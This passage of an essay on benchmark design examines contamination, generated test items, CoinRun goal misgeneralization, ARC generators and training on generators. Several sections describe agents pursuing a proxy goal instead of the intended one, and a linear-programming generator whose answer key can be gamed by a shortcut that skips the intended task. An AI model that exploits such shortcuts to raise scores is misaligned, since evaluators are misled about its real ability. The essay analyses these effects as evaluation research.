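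### What each kind of change can show

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. Scores stayed close to those on the original problems when only the names changed, but fell further when the numbers changed. Memorized answers would produce this pattern, because renaming a person doesn't change the answer, while changing the numbers usually does. Harder arithmetic would produce it too, but the team checked that the models' arithmetic stayed accurate over the range of numbers in the problems.

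Making a problem longer tests something other than leakage, because longer problems are harder for anyone. In one template, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, or $31 in all. A longer version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, and a still longer one adds a 25% discount on bills over $10. Accuracy fell more steeply with each added clause, which Mirzadeh and colleagues take as evidence against the models' reasoning. But the later clauses may be harder than the earlier ones, since a discount that applies only above a threshold requires both a comparison and a percentage. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves caution that one more clause doesn't necessarily mean one more step.

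Some generators control difficulty more exactly by starting from a graph of the solution, in which points stand for quantities and arrows for the operations that connect them. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations, and its width is the number of separate chains that the solver has to combine. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes two examples: DyVal, which composes problems from such graphs, and DARG, which uses reasoning graphs to make test items of adjustable complexity. If a model solves fresh problems with three steps but fails fresh problems with eight, memorized answers are unlikely to explain the difference, and difficulty with long chains is a more likely cause.

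A tester can also keep a problem's graph and change its story, as the ICLR post did with its scheduling problem. Since the logic is the same, a drop in score would mean that the model depended on the wording or on familiarity with the setting.

The largest score drops in GSM-Symbolic came from adding an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On a set of such problems, Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65%, and o1-preview, one of the strongest models tested, also did much worse. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same problem without the remark helped some models considerably and others hardly at all.

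Some of the drop may come from a sensible habit of treating every stated fact as relevant, since school problems seldom mention one for no reason. A pupil might also wonder whether the small kiwis were supposed to count. Scores from people on the same items would show how much of the drop is due to this habit. Leakage is a poor explanation, because the models did far better on the same templates with new numbers and no irrelevant remark. No seed of the basic test would have produced such a remark, so the weakness was found only because people thought of a new way to alter the templates.

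All three studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how large the gaps are in 2026 models. Their results suggest that renumbering was already becoming a weak test of the best models. The leading models' scores barely dropped on GSM1k, and GPT-4o's loss on GSM-Symbolic was negligible. Adding an irrelevant remark still lowered o1-preview's score, so that gap is more likely than the others to have lasted.

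### Do rewritten items resist leakage?

Many testers reword existing questions instead of building a generator. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 ways of rewording questions by deliberately training models on benchmark items. They took ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters that had passed three checks for prior leakage, and trained each on five benchmarks, one at a time. In the mild version, they mixed the items with 20,000 other examples and went through the data once. In the heavy version, they trained on the items alone and went through them three times.

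They judged each rewriting by two measures. *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewriting. *Resistance* is the share of rewritten questions on which a model's result stays the same after it has trained on the originals. Both measures compare results question by question because a model can get the same total score on two versions even if they test different things. For example, a model that gets the first two of five questions right on one version and the last two on the other scores 40% on both.

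The results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, show the trade-off.

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, heavy leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Answer options in a new order | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Six kinds of rewriting at once | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions that compare concepts | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

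The heavy leak changed the models' results on about 15% of the original questions. Combining six kinds of rewriting reduced this to 11%, but the rewriting itself changed the results of clean models on 31% of the questions, more than the leak had. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning was significantly better on every benchmark than leaving the questions alone. The four methods that wrote new questions on the same topics resisted leakage but had low fidelity.

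Sun and colleagues give examples of faulty rewrites. One method expanded "At what age can you vote?" into a passage about elections in the United States, which made the original answer incorrect. Another replaced a question about the products of a chemical reaction with a much harder one about how that reaction compares with others of its type.

However, low fidelity doesn't always mean that the question changed. Reordering the answer options doesn't change a question's content, yet it changed the result on 19% of MMLU questions. Guessing can account for much of this. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses randomly among four options on the rest, each time it is tested, would match its earlier results on only 85% of questions. The fidelity measure assumes that the first result showed the model's real ability, but a correct answer may have been a lucky guess.

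Unlike GSM-Symbolic, none of the 20 methods draws new numbers at random and computes the new answer. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on rewording to protect a benchmark from leakage, but it doesn't show how well a generator resists leakage.

### An invited leak

PARAMETR-Bench, a 2026 pilot, is designed to test whether future models gain an advantage from training on published test items. An independent researcher trained in particle physics wrote a generator for four multi-step data-analysis tasks, such as calculating a particle's mass from simulated detector readings. The generator also fills in the marking criteria, so they always fit the data. The researcher drew two sets of four seeds, published one with its data and answers, and kept the other private. If future models do better on the published set than on the private one, the items have leaked into their training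 and raised their scores.

At publication, the project had no result to report, because there had not yet been time to train a model on the data. The four models tested so far provide only a baseline. The eventual comparison may also be too small to detect a modest leak. Each set yields about 1,900 pass-or-fail judgements per model, but these come from only 16 task instances, and a mistake early in a task spoils the later steps, so the effective number of items is far below 1,900. If scores typically vary by 25 points from one instance to another, the two sets would have to differ by about 17 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Finding no difference would also be hard to interpret, since developers may never have collected the published files.

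In the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro approached one seed of the particle task in a way the author didn't expect. The solver is supposed to read the detector's layout from an image, but the model never opened the image and worked out the layout from the data instead. It therefore bypassed the image reading that the author had meant to test. The answer was still legitimate, because the task description states a simplification that makes this workaround possible. A new seed wouldn't prevent the workaround as long as the description keeps that simplification.

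## What does a fixed generator leave out?

CoinRun is a video game that researchers at OpenAI built to test whether AI agents can handle levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left and has to run and jump past saws, pits and monsters to reach a coin. A program builds each level from a seed, which determines the number of sections, their length and height, and the number of obstacles. There are about four billion seeds, so an agent rarely has to play the same level twice, but the coin is at the far right in every level.

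### What the endless levels established

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun to measure how far agents had merely learned the particular levels they practised on. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The only reward was for reaching the coin. Some agents practised on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, and all of them then played new levels from the same generator. These are some of the results for the better of two network designs:

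| Levels available for practice | Practice levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| No limit | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent that practised on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. The number of levels needed to close this gap varied from game to game. In a maze game from the same study, agents that practised on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but 87% of new ones, and the gap closed at around 100,000 mazes.

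*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The team also trained agents the traditional way, on levels in a fixed order, restarting from the first level after every failure. In most games these agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

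These results are good evidence about memorization, because an agent that does well on thousands of levels it has never seen can't be replaying a memorized route. But the scores don't show what the agent has learned to do instead.

### Moving the coin

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that has learned to fetch the coin behaves the same as one that has learned to go right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by changing the generator. They trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

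Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%, because a character heading right often bumps into the coin. The difference of 3.6 points is far more than sampling error would produce with so many levels, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was just better at avoiding monsters and pits. They were promoting a company's method for solving the problem, so they had an interest in the standard agent doing poorly.

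It isn't settled whether the coin influenced the agents at all. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see, and found that their agents missed the real one somewhat less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible, and their agent earned nearly the same reward. Either way, the coin mattered much less than one would guess from the scores on ordinary levels.

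Training on more levels didn't help. Shah and colleagues used almost 100 million, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues, and the agents still learned to run to the end. They then trained agents on levels where the coin was placed anywhere in the last 20%, and these agents found it wherever it was, even in the first 80%. The coin's position changed in steps of 10%, so three positions seem to have been enough. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results.

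A little variation is not always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around that corner, the agents still treated the corner as the goal, and they relied on the cheese's location until the region was quite large.

### Why more seeds can't help

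As the coin illustrates, a generator's items can't test whether a system depends on a feature that the generator holds constant. Suppose that two systems behave identically whenever the feature has its usual value, and the generator never changes it. The two systems then get the same result on every seed. Their true scores on the support are therefore equal, and a larger sample only measures that score more precisely.

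Changing one feature also answers only one question. After Langosco and colleagues learned that their agents weren't pursuing the coin, they still didn't know whether the agents were heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Ordinary levels can't distinguish these two either, so they built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The agent went straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, so colour and shape always went together during training. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went for the gem, which means it had been relying mainly on colour.

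Adding the missing variation to a generator may not be enough to reveal the fault. Suppose a tester moves the coin in 2% of levels, and an agent solves 98% of ordinary levels but only 59% of the altered ones. Its average falls from 98% to 97.2%, a drop most people would ignore. The tester has to report the altered levels separately, because even when there are enough of them to teach an agent during training, there can be too few to noticeably change its average score in a test.

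### Oversight, convenience and necessity

Designers hold some features constant because it doesn't occur to them that those features matter. The coin is only partly an example. Its position was a deliberate choice in a game meant to be easy enough for existing algorithms, and the same paper introduced a harder game with several coins scattered at random. But the designers seem to have overlooked how the fixed position would affect the interpretation of scores. The later Procgen paper contained a clue. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents that couldn't see the screen, to find out what score an agent could get trivially. In CoinRun such an agent earned 5 points out of 10, which means that it reached the coin in about half the levels.

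A less obvious constant is that Procgen's mazes have exactly one route between any two points, because the program builds them with a standard method, Kruskal's algorithm. An agent therefore never has to choose the shorter of two routes, however complicated the maze is.

Other constants were chosen for convenience. All 16 Procgen games use the same 64-by-64-pixel screen and the same list of 15 actions, so that one training program can run them all. The games also require little memory, because the designers wanted to study other difficulties first. Several games have much harder variants that do require memory, with larger worlds or a narrower view.

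In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) catalogued 55 environments for testing agents on unfamiliar situations. Of these, 76% vary the starting situation, such as the layout of a level, and 53% vary how the environment looks. Only 36% vary what earns a reward, and 35% vary how the world responds to the agent's actions. They attribute this difference to convenience, since rearranging or repainting objects is usually easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

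Finally, some things have to stay constant for the score to mean anything. If a level is impossible, the tester learns nothing about the agent from its failure. Procgen's designers believe that more than 99% of their levels are solvable, which they achieve partly by restricting what the program may build. In one game it places each new platform within reach, and in another it never puts two spike traps side by side, because together they might block the way. The spike rule presumably excludes some solvable levels too. A generator that supplies its own answer key is similarly restricted to problems whose answers its author knows how to compute or build in.

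The reason a generator holds something fixed determines the remedy. An oversight may take only a few lines of code to fix, removing a convenience takes money and computing time, and a necessity requires a different kind of test. But someone has to notice the oversight first. CoinRun also always has one coin, downward gravity, deadly saws and countless other constants. Most of these probably don't matter for most purposes, but the scores don't show which ones do.

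### Seeds and dials

Kirk and colleagues argue that relying purely on procedural generation holds back research, because a seed sets every feature of a level at once. A researcher can't ask for the same level with a wider pit, or for a hundred levels that differ only in the number of monsters. Experiments can differ only in how many levels the agent may practise on. If the agent does badly, researchers can't tell which feature was responsible without sorting the levels by hand or taking the generator apart.

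They recommend combining random generation with features the researcher can set directly. One of their examples is Obstacle Tower, where a program lays out the floors of a building while the researcher controls how the floors look and, to some extent, how complicated they are. The other is MiniHack, where the researcher describes as much of a level as she likes in a special language and a program can fill in the rest.

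Adjustable parameters let a tester target specific conditions. In one of the survey's examples, an agent trains in some worlds where friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in others where gravity varies over that range while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 uses conditions covered in training. Setting both to 0.5 tests a new combination of familiar values, and setting friction to 0.2 tests a value outside the training range. A purely random generator would mix these cases, and the agent's average score would hide the differences between them.

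Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to handle entirely new values. But in the coin experiment, Shah and colleagues' agents found coins in parts of the level where none had appeared in training. One explanation is that moving the coin a little during training made going right unreliable, while going to the coin always worked. How far an agent can generalize beyond its training range may therefore depend on which simpler strategies the training has ruled out.

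However, a control only helps with a feature that somebody has thought of. A version of CoinRun with separate controls for pits, saws and monsters would have given researchers far more precise results, but it would still have put the coin at the far right. Researchers can look for unnoticed constants by comparing generators written by different people, much as Cronbach proposed having two teams build a test from one specification. The original CoinRun paper cites an earlier study in which agents' success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which level generators they had trained with.

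### Does a fixed program cap its tasks?

Chollet's version of the relocation objection, from 2019, doesn't depend on any particular oversight. He argued that a fixed "master" program puts a cap on the diversity and complexity of the tasks it generates, besides being something that developers might reverse-engineer. One can make the first claim exact with a measure called Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of an item x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. One way to output x is to store the generator G and run it on the right seed s. So

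K(x) ≤ |G| + |s| + c,

where |G| and |s| are the lengths of the generator and the seed, and c is a small constant for the instruction to run one on the other. An item's description never needs to be much longer than the generator plus its seed.

A fixed seed length limits both the number of items a generator can produce and their complexity. With 32-bit seeds, CoinRun can have at most 2³² levels. If seeds can be any length, neither limit applies. A ten-line program can write out an addition problem with a million random digits, and almost no such problem has a description much shorter than itself.

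But all the extra complexity in that sum comes from the seed, which is random. The rules of the task are in the generator, so a longer seed only gives new arrangements of the same rules, unless the generator runs its seed as a program. Only two numbers change between the crate generator's 9,604 problems, so anyone who already has the generator needs only 14 bits to specify any one of them. Chollet's point about diversity is right if it is taken as a claim about the variety of rules.

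His point about complexity holds only if complexity means length of description. It doesn't hold for difficulty, because short programs can produce extremely hard problems. A few lines of code can choose two random 300-digit primes, multiply them, and output the product as a number to be factored. The program has the answer because it started with the factors, but no publicly known method would let today's computers recover them in a reasonable time. Given unlimited time, a solver with a copy of the generator could try every seed until the question came up. The cap therefore limits how much information a solver needs, but the computation required can still be enormous.

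This reply answers the concern about difficulty but not the one about coverage. A system with a fast factoring method would solve all of these problems but might still be unable to read an invoice. Harder items also wouldn't narrow the 57% to 97% range in the accounting example.

The cap is also too loose to explain what real generators leave out. A megabyte of code is eight million bits, enough for a great many rules. CoinRun's designers could have moved the coin with a small change to their program, so they were far below the cap.

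### A generator narrower than its task

Some generators can be compared with an original benchmark. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) provides generators for all 400 training puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People made the original examples by hand, typically three to five per puzzle. Moffitt wanted to produce many more, as faithful to the originals as possible.

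He warns of a mistake he calls *under-specification*, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of input that belong to the original task. One puzzle shows three rectangles, some with holes. The solver has to draw a green border around each rectangle and colour the holes yellow. A generator that made only solid rectangles would be easier to write, but a program that drew the borders and never filled a hole would then pass every test.

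To guard against this, Moffitt gives each generator a function that must reproduce every original example of its puzzle exactly. He worked out the necessary settings by hand, such as the position and size of each rectangle and hole. A generator that couldn't draw holes would fail this test. All 400 generators pass, which is more than had been demonstrated for the two earlier ARC generators he compares his work with.

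The check shows that a generator can reproduce the few original examples, but not that it covers everything else the puzzle's author would have accepted. It also doesn't test the generator's random choice of settings, because the function supplies them itself. In the code that Moffitt prints for the rectangle puzzle, the generator chooses new random settings if the holes cover fewer than six squares in total, so by default it never produces three solid rectangles. Six is also the smallest total in the original examples, so this may be deliberate imitation. But a program written to solve the puzzle would pass even if it crashed when there were no holes, however many examples the generator supplied.

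Moffitt's second check compares generators by testing their examples with programs that other researchers wrote to solve the puzzles. The programs solved every ARC-GEN example he tried, which is good evidence that the examples follow the right rules. But a generator that left out the awkward cases would also get a perfect result, so this check provides no evidence against under-specification.

The same comparison includes RE-ARC, an older generator that deliberately goes beyond the original puzzles. For the rectangle puzzle, it varies the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid. One collection of solving programs succeeded on all of ARC-GEN's examples but had a success rate of only 3.7% on RE-ARC's. Many of them had presumably relied on something that the original puzzles held constant, as the CoinRun agents relied on the position of the coin. CoinRun's designers had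 said that the goal was to collect the coin, but nobody had said whether the rectangles must be pink or whether there must be three. A program that depends on either may therefore be making a mistake, or it may be solving the puzzle its author intended.

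## What happens when developers train on the generator?

Developers can practise without limit on a published generator, and Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, saw this as a weakness of CoinRun. He also objected that a generator can produce only limited diversity, but unlimited practice would remain a problem even if a generator covered its target domain perfectly.

### Buying a score

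Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill at a task by building in knowledge of it or supplying enough training data, without making the system any better at learning. His example is a lookup table that stores many game situations, each with the right move. In a new situation, the system plays the move stored for the most similar one. This system barely generalizes, but he thinks it could handle any video game if developers filled the table densely enough.

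He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Roughly, each task contributes

skill × difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience).

A benchmark score usually measures only skill, so two systems could both score 95% even if one had practiced on a hundred levels and the other on ten million. Chollet recommends that a test of general intelligence avoid tasks "for which new data can be generated at will".

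The lookup table works only if there are few possible questions or similar questions have similar answers, so it is less powerful than he suggests. There are nearly 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers. A table of a billion sums would almost never contain a newly generated one, and the most similar stored sum would have the wrong answer. A system that gets such sums right must have learned some procedure for adding.

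A system trained on a generator may learn to handle only what that generator produces. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Chollet points out that it could play only a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and that ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

### Does the code give the answers away?

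Chollet also feared that developers could reverse-engineer the "master" program behind a generated test, which alone would let them solve every task. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies from human intelligence tests, which Chollet considered a similar case. He thinks the developers, rather than the program, solve the test in such cases, because they work out the general form of the problems and write the solution into the program.

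He is right about the crate generator, since the line of code that computes the answer key is also the solution. The same is true of some of the 400 generators that *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces for training language models. In one, the model has to sort a list, and a sorting program checks the answer. Another adapts a problem from a 2018 Chinese programming olympiad and computes the answer with the algorithm that solves the original. A language model that can't run code still has to carry out the steps itself, but a developer could use these programs to write any number of worked solutions to train it on.

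The argument fails if the generator chooses the answer first and builds the question around it, as with the product of two secret primes. Three of Zeng and colleagues' generators work this way:

- To make a Sudoku, the program scrambles a completed grid in ways that keep it valid, then blanks out some cells.
- To make a calculus problem, it builds a random function, differentiates it, and asks for a function with that derivative. It marks the response by differentiating it, so it never has to integrate anything.
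- To make a route-finding problem, it puts the points of a network in a random order and links each to the next, then adds other links as distractions. The solver has to find a route that visits every point once.

Developers who have the code can see how the program turns an answer into a puzzle, but they can't see which answer it used for a particular puzzle. The puzzle can still be easy to solve, as ordinary software solves a newspaper Sudoku in an instant. The seeds also have to be long, or a solver could try them all. If a puzzle generator used 32-bit seeds, as CoinRun does, a solver trying a million seeds a second could regenerate every puzzle with its answer in about 72 minutes.

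Ren and colleagues' linear-programming benchmark also starts from the answer, but its code reveals a shortcut. The program chooses the best plan x and then sets every limit to exactly the amount that x uses. Suppose a bakery earns 4 on a loaf and 7 on a cake. A loaf takes 2 units of flour and 1 hour of oven time, and a cake takes 1 unit and 3 hours. The bakery has 8 units of flour and 9 hours. A solver who knows the generator can skip the search for the best plan and assume that both resources run out:

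2x₁ + x₂ = 8 and x₁ + 3x₂ = 9.

The solution is 3 loaves and 2 cakes, which gives the correct profit of 26. The trick works for any number of products and limits because, by the earlier proof, the maximum profit is λᵀb and any y with Ay = b reaches it. If the equations have many solutions, they all give the right profit, and the benchmark scores only the profit.

Real businesses usually have some resources left over. If the bakery had 20 units of flour, the best plan would be 9 loaves and no cakes, for a profit of 36. The shortcut would give 10.2 loaves and −0.4 cakes, for a profit of 38.

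A solver who uses the shortcut still has to extract the numbers from the text, which is a large part of the challenge. But two typical mistakes that Ren and colleagues list, reversing an inequality and minimizing instead of maximizing, would no longer matter. A model trained on millions of these problems might learn to ignore the words "at most" and "maximize", and its score would rise while it became worse at real planning. The designers could fix this by raising some limits above what x uses and setting the matching weights in λ to zero, which keeps x optimal. The flaw is therefore not inherent to planted answers.

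### What models learn from generated practice

Training on generators has become common. In the usual method, a program writes a problem, the model attempts it several times, and the program marks the attempts. Training then makes responses like the successful ones more likely. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) released more than 100 generators for this purpose, covering subjects from algebra to games. *TRON* (2026) adds 520 that produce visual problems, and *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses a broad collection of generators to train models on written-out answers instead of rewards.

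Models readily improve on new problems from the generators they are trained on. Because every training problem is new, the rewards during training measure performance on unseen items. In Reasoning Gym, these rewards rose sharply in most categories, partly because the model also earned a small reward for formatting its answers correctly. Zeng and colleagues trained a model of 7 billion parameters on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. When they used only the easiest settings, the model mastered the hardest problems those settings produced and stopped learning. Their own method raises the difficulty whenever the model gets 90% of the current hardest problems right.

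A stronger test uses problems from generators the model has never trained on. The table shows results from Stojanovski and colleagues, who trained one 3-billion-parameter model separately for each experiment.

| Practice | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other algebra generators | Unseen algebra generator | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| Other arithmetic generators | Unseen arithmetic generator | 89.7% | 96.0% |
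| Other game generators | Unseen game generator | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Algorithm generators | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithm generators | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Algebra generators | ARC-style puzzles | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Mathematics generators | GSM8K | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Mathematics generators | MATH | 48.5% | 58.2% |

The first three rows are weak evidence, because each comes from 50 problems and three runs. The 3.3% result for games is about five correct answers in 150 attempts, which is little support for Stojanovski and colleagues' suggestion that training can create entirely new reasoning abilities. The gains in algebra and geometry after training on algorithms are much larger. Some of this may come from learning to present answers in a form that the marking program accepts, which would help in many subjects at once. That can't be the only effect of training, though, since scores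 on the ARC-style puzzles fell.

Zeng and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. They set aside 50 of their 400 generators, then trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. All four did better on the 50 unseen generators as the number of training generators grew. A single generator can supply endless problems, so the improvement must have come from the variety of generators, not the amount of data.

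The gains were smaller on outside benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on all 400 generators, and its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. More training on its original data added only 0.49 points and took over three times as much computing. That comparison overstates the generators' advantage, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the original data. In a fairer comparison, which started from a different model and gave both kinds of training the same number of steps, training on the generators scored about two points higher than training on a good collection of 103,000 mathematics problems.

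The Reasoning Gym results on outside tests were mixed. The half-point gain on GSM8K is well within sampling error. The 9.7-point gain on MATH is too large to be explained by sampling error, but a second model that had the same kind of training gained only 1.1 points. Part of the larger gain may also have come from learning how to set out answers, because the MATH test gave no worked examples to show this, while the GSM8K test began with eight.

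### Practising the task without seeing the test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies this effect in ordinary benchmarks. It defines "training on the test task" as using knowledge of a test's tasks when choosing what to train on. No test item has to leak, and the paper doesn't describe the practice as cheating. But it makes comparisons between models misleading, because some have been trained more on the tested tasks than others.

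They propose giving every model the same practice on the task before testing it. On MMLU, newer models had seemed to use computing power more efficiently than older ones, but after this adjustment both followed the same trend. Abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models also appeared in smaller ones, so their emergence looked much less sudden. Much of the apparent progress on MMLU therefore came from familiarity with its style of multiple-choice question.

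*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning. Models with extra training for reasoning scored 27 points higher on average than the base models they came from. Most of that lead disappeared after a round of reinforcement learning adapted all the models to the test's tasks. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill and other models trained on a stronger model's outputs kept an advantage.

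Both studies assume that the preparatory training mainly makes a model familiar with the task. If it also teaches the ability being tested, a weaker model could catch up by actually improving, and the adjustment would hide a difference that existed before the training. With a generator, a tester can easily give every model the same million practice problems. The tester could also record how quickly each model improves, which is closer to what Chollet wanted to measure.

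### ARC and the opposite policy

Chollet tried to follow his own advice with ARC by making most of its tasks by hand and choosing kinds he thought would be hard to generate automatically. The original collection had 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 200 private ones. Each task had its own rule, so knowing the rules of the training tasks wouldn't directly solve the others.

Others soon wrote the generators he had left out. RE-ARC and ARC-GEN both cover all 400 training tasks. Moffitt found that writing a task's generator was usually easier than writing a program to solve it. Someone writing a generator can start from the finished grid and work backwards to the puzzle. These generators produce new examples of known tasks. BARC also mutates and recombines its generators to make thousands of variations, although nearly a third of the generators it started from have produced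 incorrect results.

The makers of ARC released a successor, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Reported scores on it rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026, so withholding a generator did not keep the test difficult for long. We can't tell from these scores whether the systems had become better at abstract reasoning or had practised on more puzzles of this kind, because the systems differed in many other ways and the scores don't include how many ARC-like puzzles each had trained on. A developer could test this by training the same model with and without such puzzles, then comparing the two versions on ARC and on unrelated reasoning tasks.

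Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, checked whether models that solve ARC tasks can use the rules in other ways. Besides completing a grid, the models had to:

- write the rule as a program,
- tell valid examples from invalid ones,
- make a new example,
- repair a faulty one,
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

On the 400 original training tasks, three leading commercial models completed 84% to 89% of the grids. Across the five models tested, only 21% to 58% of tasks passed all five additional checks.

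As with the "reasoning gap", much of this drop could come from the scoring rule, because a model with an independent 80% chance of passing each check has only a 33% chance of passing all five. The results were also unstable. GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both, so many of its failures were on tasks it could sometimes pass.

Beger and colleagues then wrote 50 new tasks, on which the models passed all five checks only 1% to 8% of the time. At least two of the five models, or their predecessors, had reportedly trained on the original tasks, so familiarity may explain part of the difference. But Beger and colleagues estimate that the new tasks are harder than the originals. They kept a task if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, and did not record how long solving it took. Without a timed comparison like the one for GSM1k, nobody can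 say how much of the drop is due to difficulty.

### Testing on generators that nobody practised on

Practising on a generator may teach the ability it is meant to test, as it could with the company's arithmetic, and a model that practises on enough varied generators may learn to reason. Zeng and colleagues' results give some support to this view.

Testing on whole unseen generators is a fair check on this reply because it measures only the gains from practice that carry over. Suppose a model scores 35% on every generator before training. After training, it scores 95% on new problems from the generators it practised on and 40% on problems from unseen generators. The familiar generators alone would suggest a gain of 60 points, but only 5 of those points carried over. If the score on unseen generators had risen to 90% instead, dismissing the improvement as mere practice would make little sense.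 The developer may train on anything except the unseen generators, so the test doesn't depend on a promise not to practise.

Chollet proposed a similar test for games. A developer trains a system on one game, and an independent examiner then introduces variants with rules the developer hasn't seen. The score depends on how much experience the system needs to play the variants well.

However, the unseen generators have to differ substantially from the practice ones. Zeng and colleagues chose theirs at random from a collection that includes close relatives, such as a logic puzzle called Binario and a version of it with one rule removed. If one of such a pair is in the test, there is a 64% chance that the other is among the 256 practice generators. Holding out whole families of related generators would be a stricter test, and using generators written by another team would be stricter still.

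The number of generators also limits the precision of the result. The test used 50 problems from each of 50 generators, or 2,500 in all. If the correlation within a generator is 0.5, then by the earlier formula these give only as much precision as about 98 independent problems.

A generator also can no longer serve as an unseen test once a developer trains on it. Zeng and colleagues trained their final models on all 400 of their generators, so testing those models on unseen ones would require writing more, which takes expert work. When the team asked leading language models to write generators, the team had trouble getting clear instructions, valid and varied problems, and reliable marking.

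### Keeping the generator secret

Testers could instead keep their existing generator, or just its seeds, secret. Hiding only the seeds prevents leakage but still lets developers practice on other questions from the generator. Hiding the generator makes practice harder but doesn't rule it out. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* points out that testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it, which could keep them. From a few thousand questions, its staff could probably write a good imitation of the generator, since RE-ARC and ARC-GEN were written from only a handful of examples of each puzzle.

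A tester could also publish many generators and keep secret which ones the next test will use. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model in which an employer announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting a worker's results. Under certain assumptions, including that the worker dislikes risk, this makes the worker spread effort over several tasks and can work better than any fully open scheme. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know which 20 of 400 generators will count has a reason to prepare for all of them. The developer would still be practicing for the test, but with the kind of varied practice that most improved performance on unseen generators.

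Secrecy also makes a test harder to trust. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The two are hard to separate in a generator, because the same code produces the questions and contains the design choices that outsiders need to check. Outsiders would struggle to discover from a published description that every limit in a linear program is exactly used up, or that a coin never moves. One compromise is to publish the code when the generator is retired, so that others can look for such faults before relying on its old scores.

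## Do people who try to fool the model find what a program cannot?

A generator varies only the features its programmers chose to vary. In adversarial collection, the people who try to fool a model can use anything they know, including things the researchers who hired them never considered.

### A round of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used this method to test natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a passage and a statement, then decides whether the passage makes the statement true, makes it false or leaves it open. The best models were already getting about 90% on the usual tests, but there was growing evidence that they exploited accidental patterns in them. Each round of the new test had four steps:

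1. A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, gets a passage and one of the three answers, and writes a statement for which that answer is correct.
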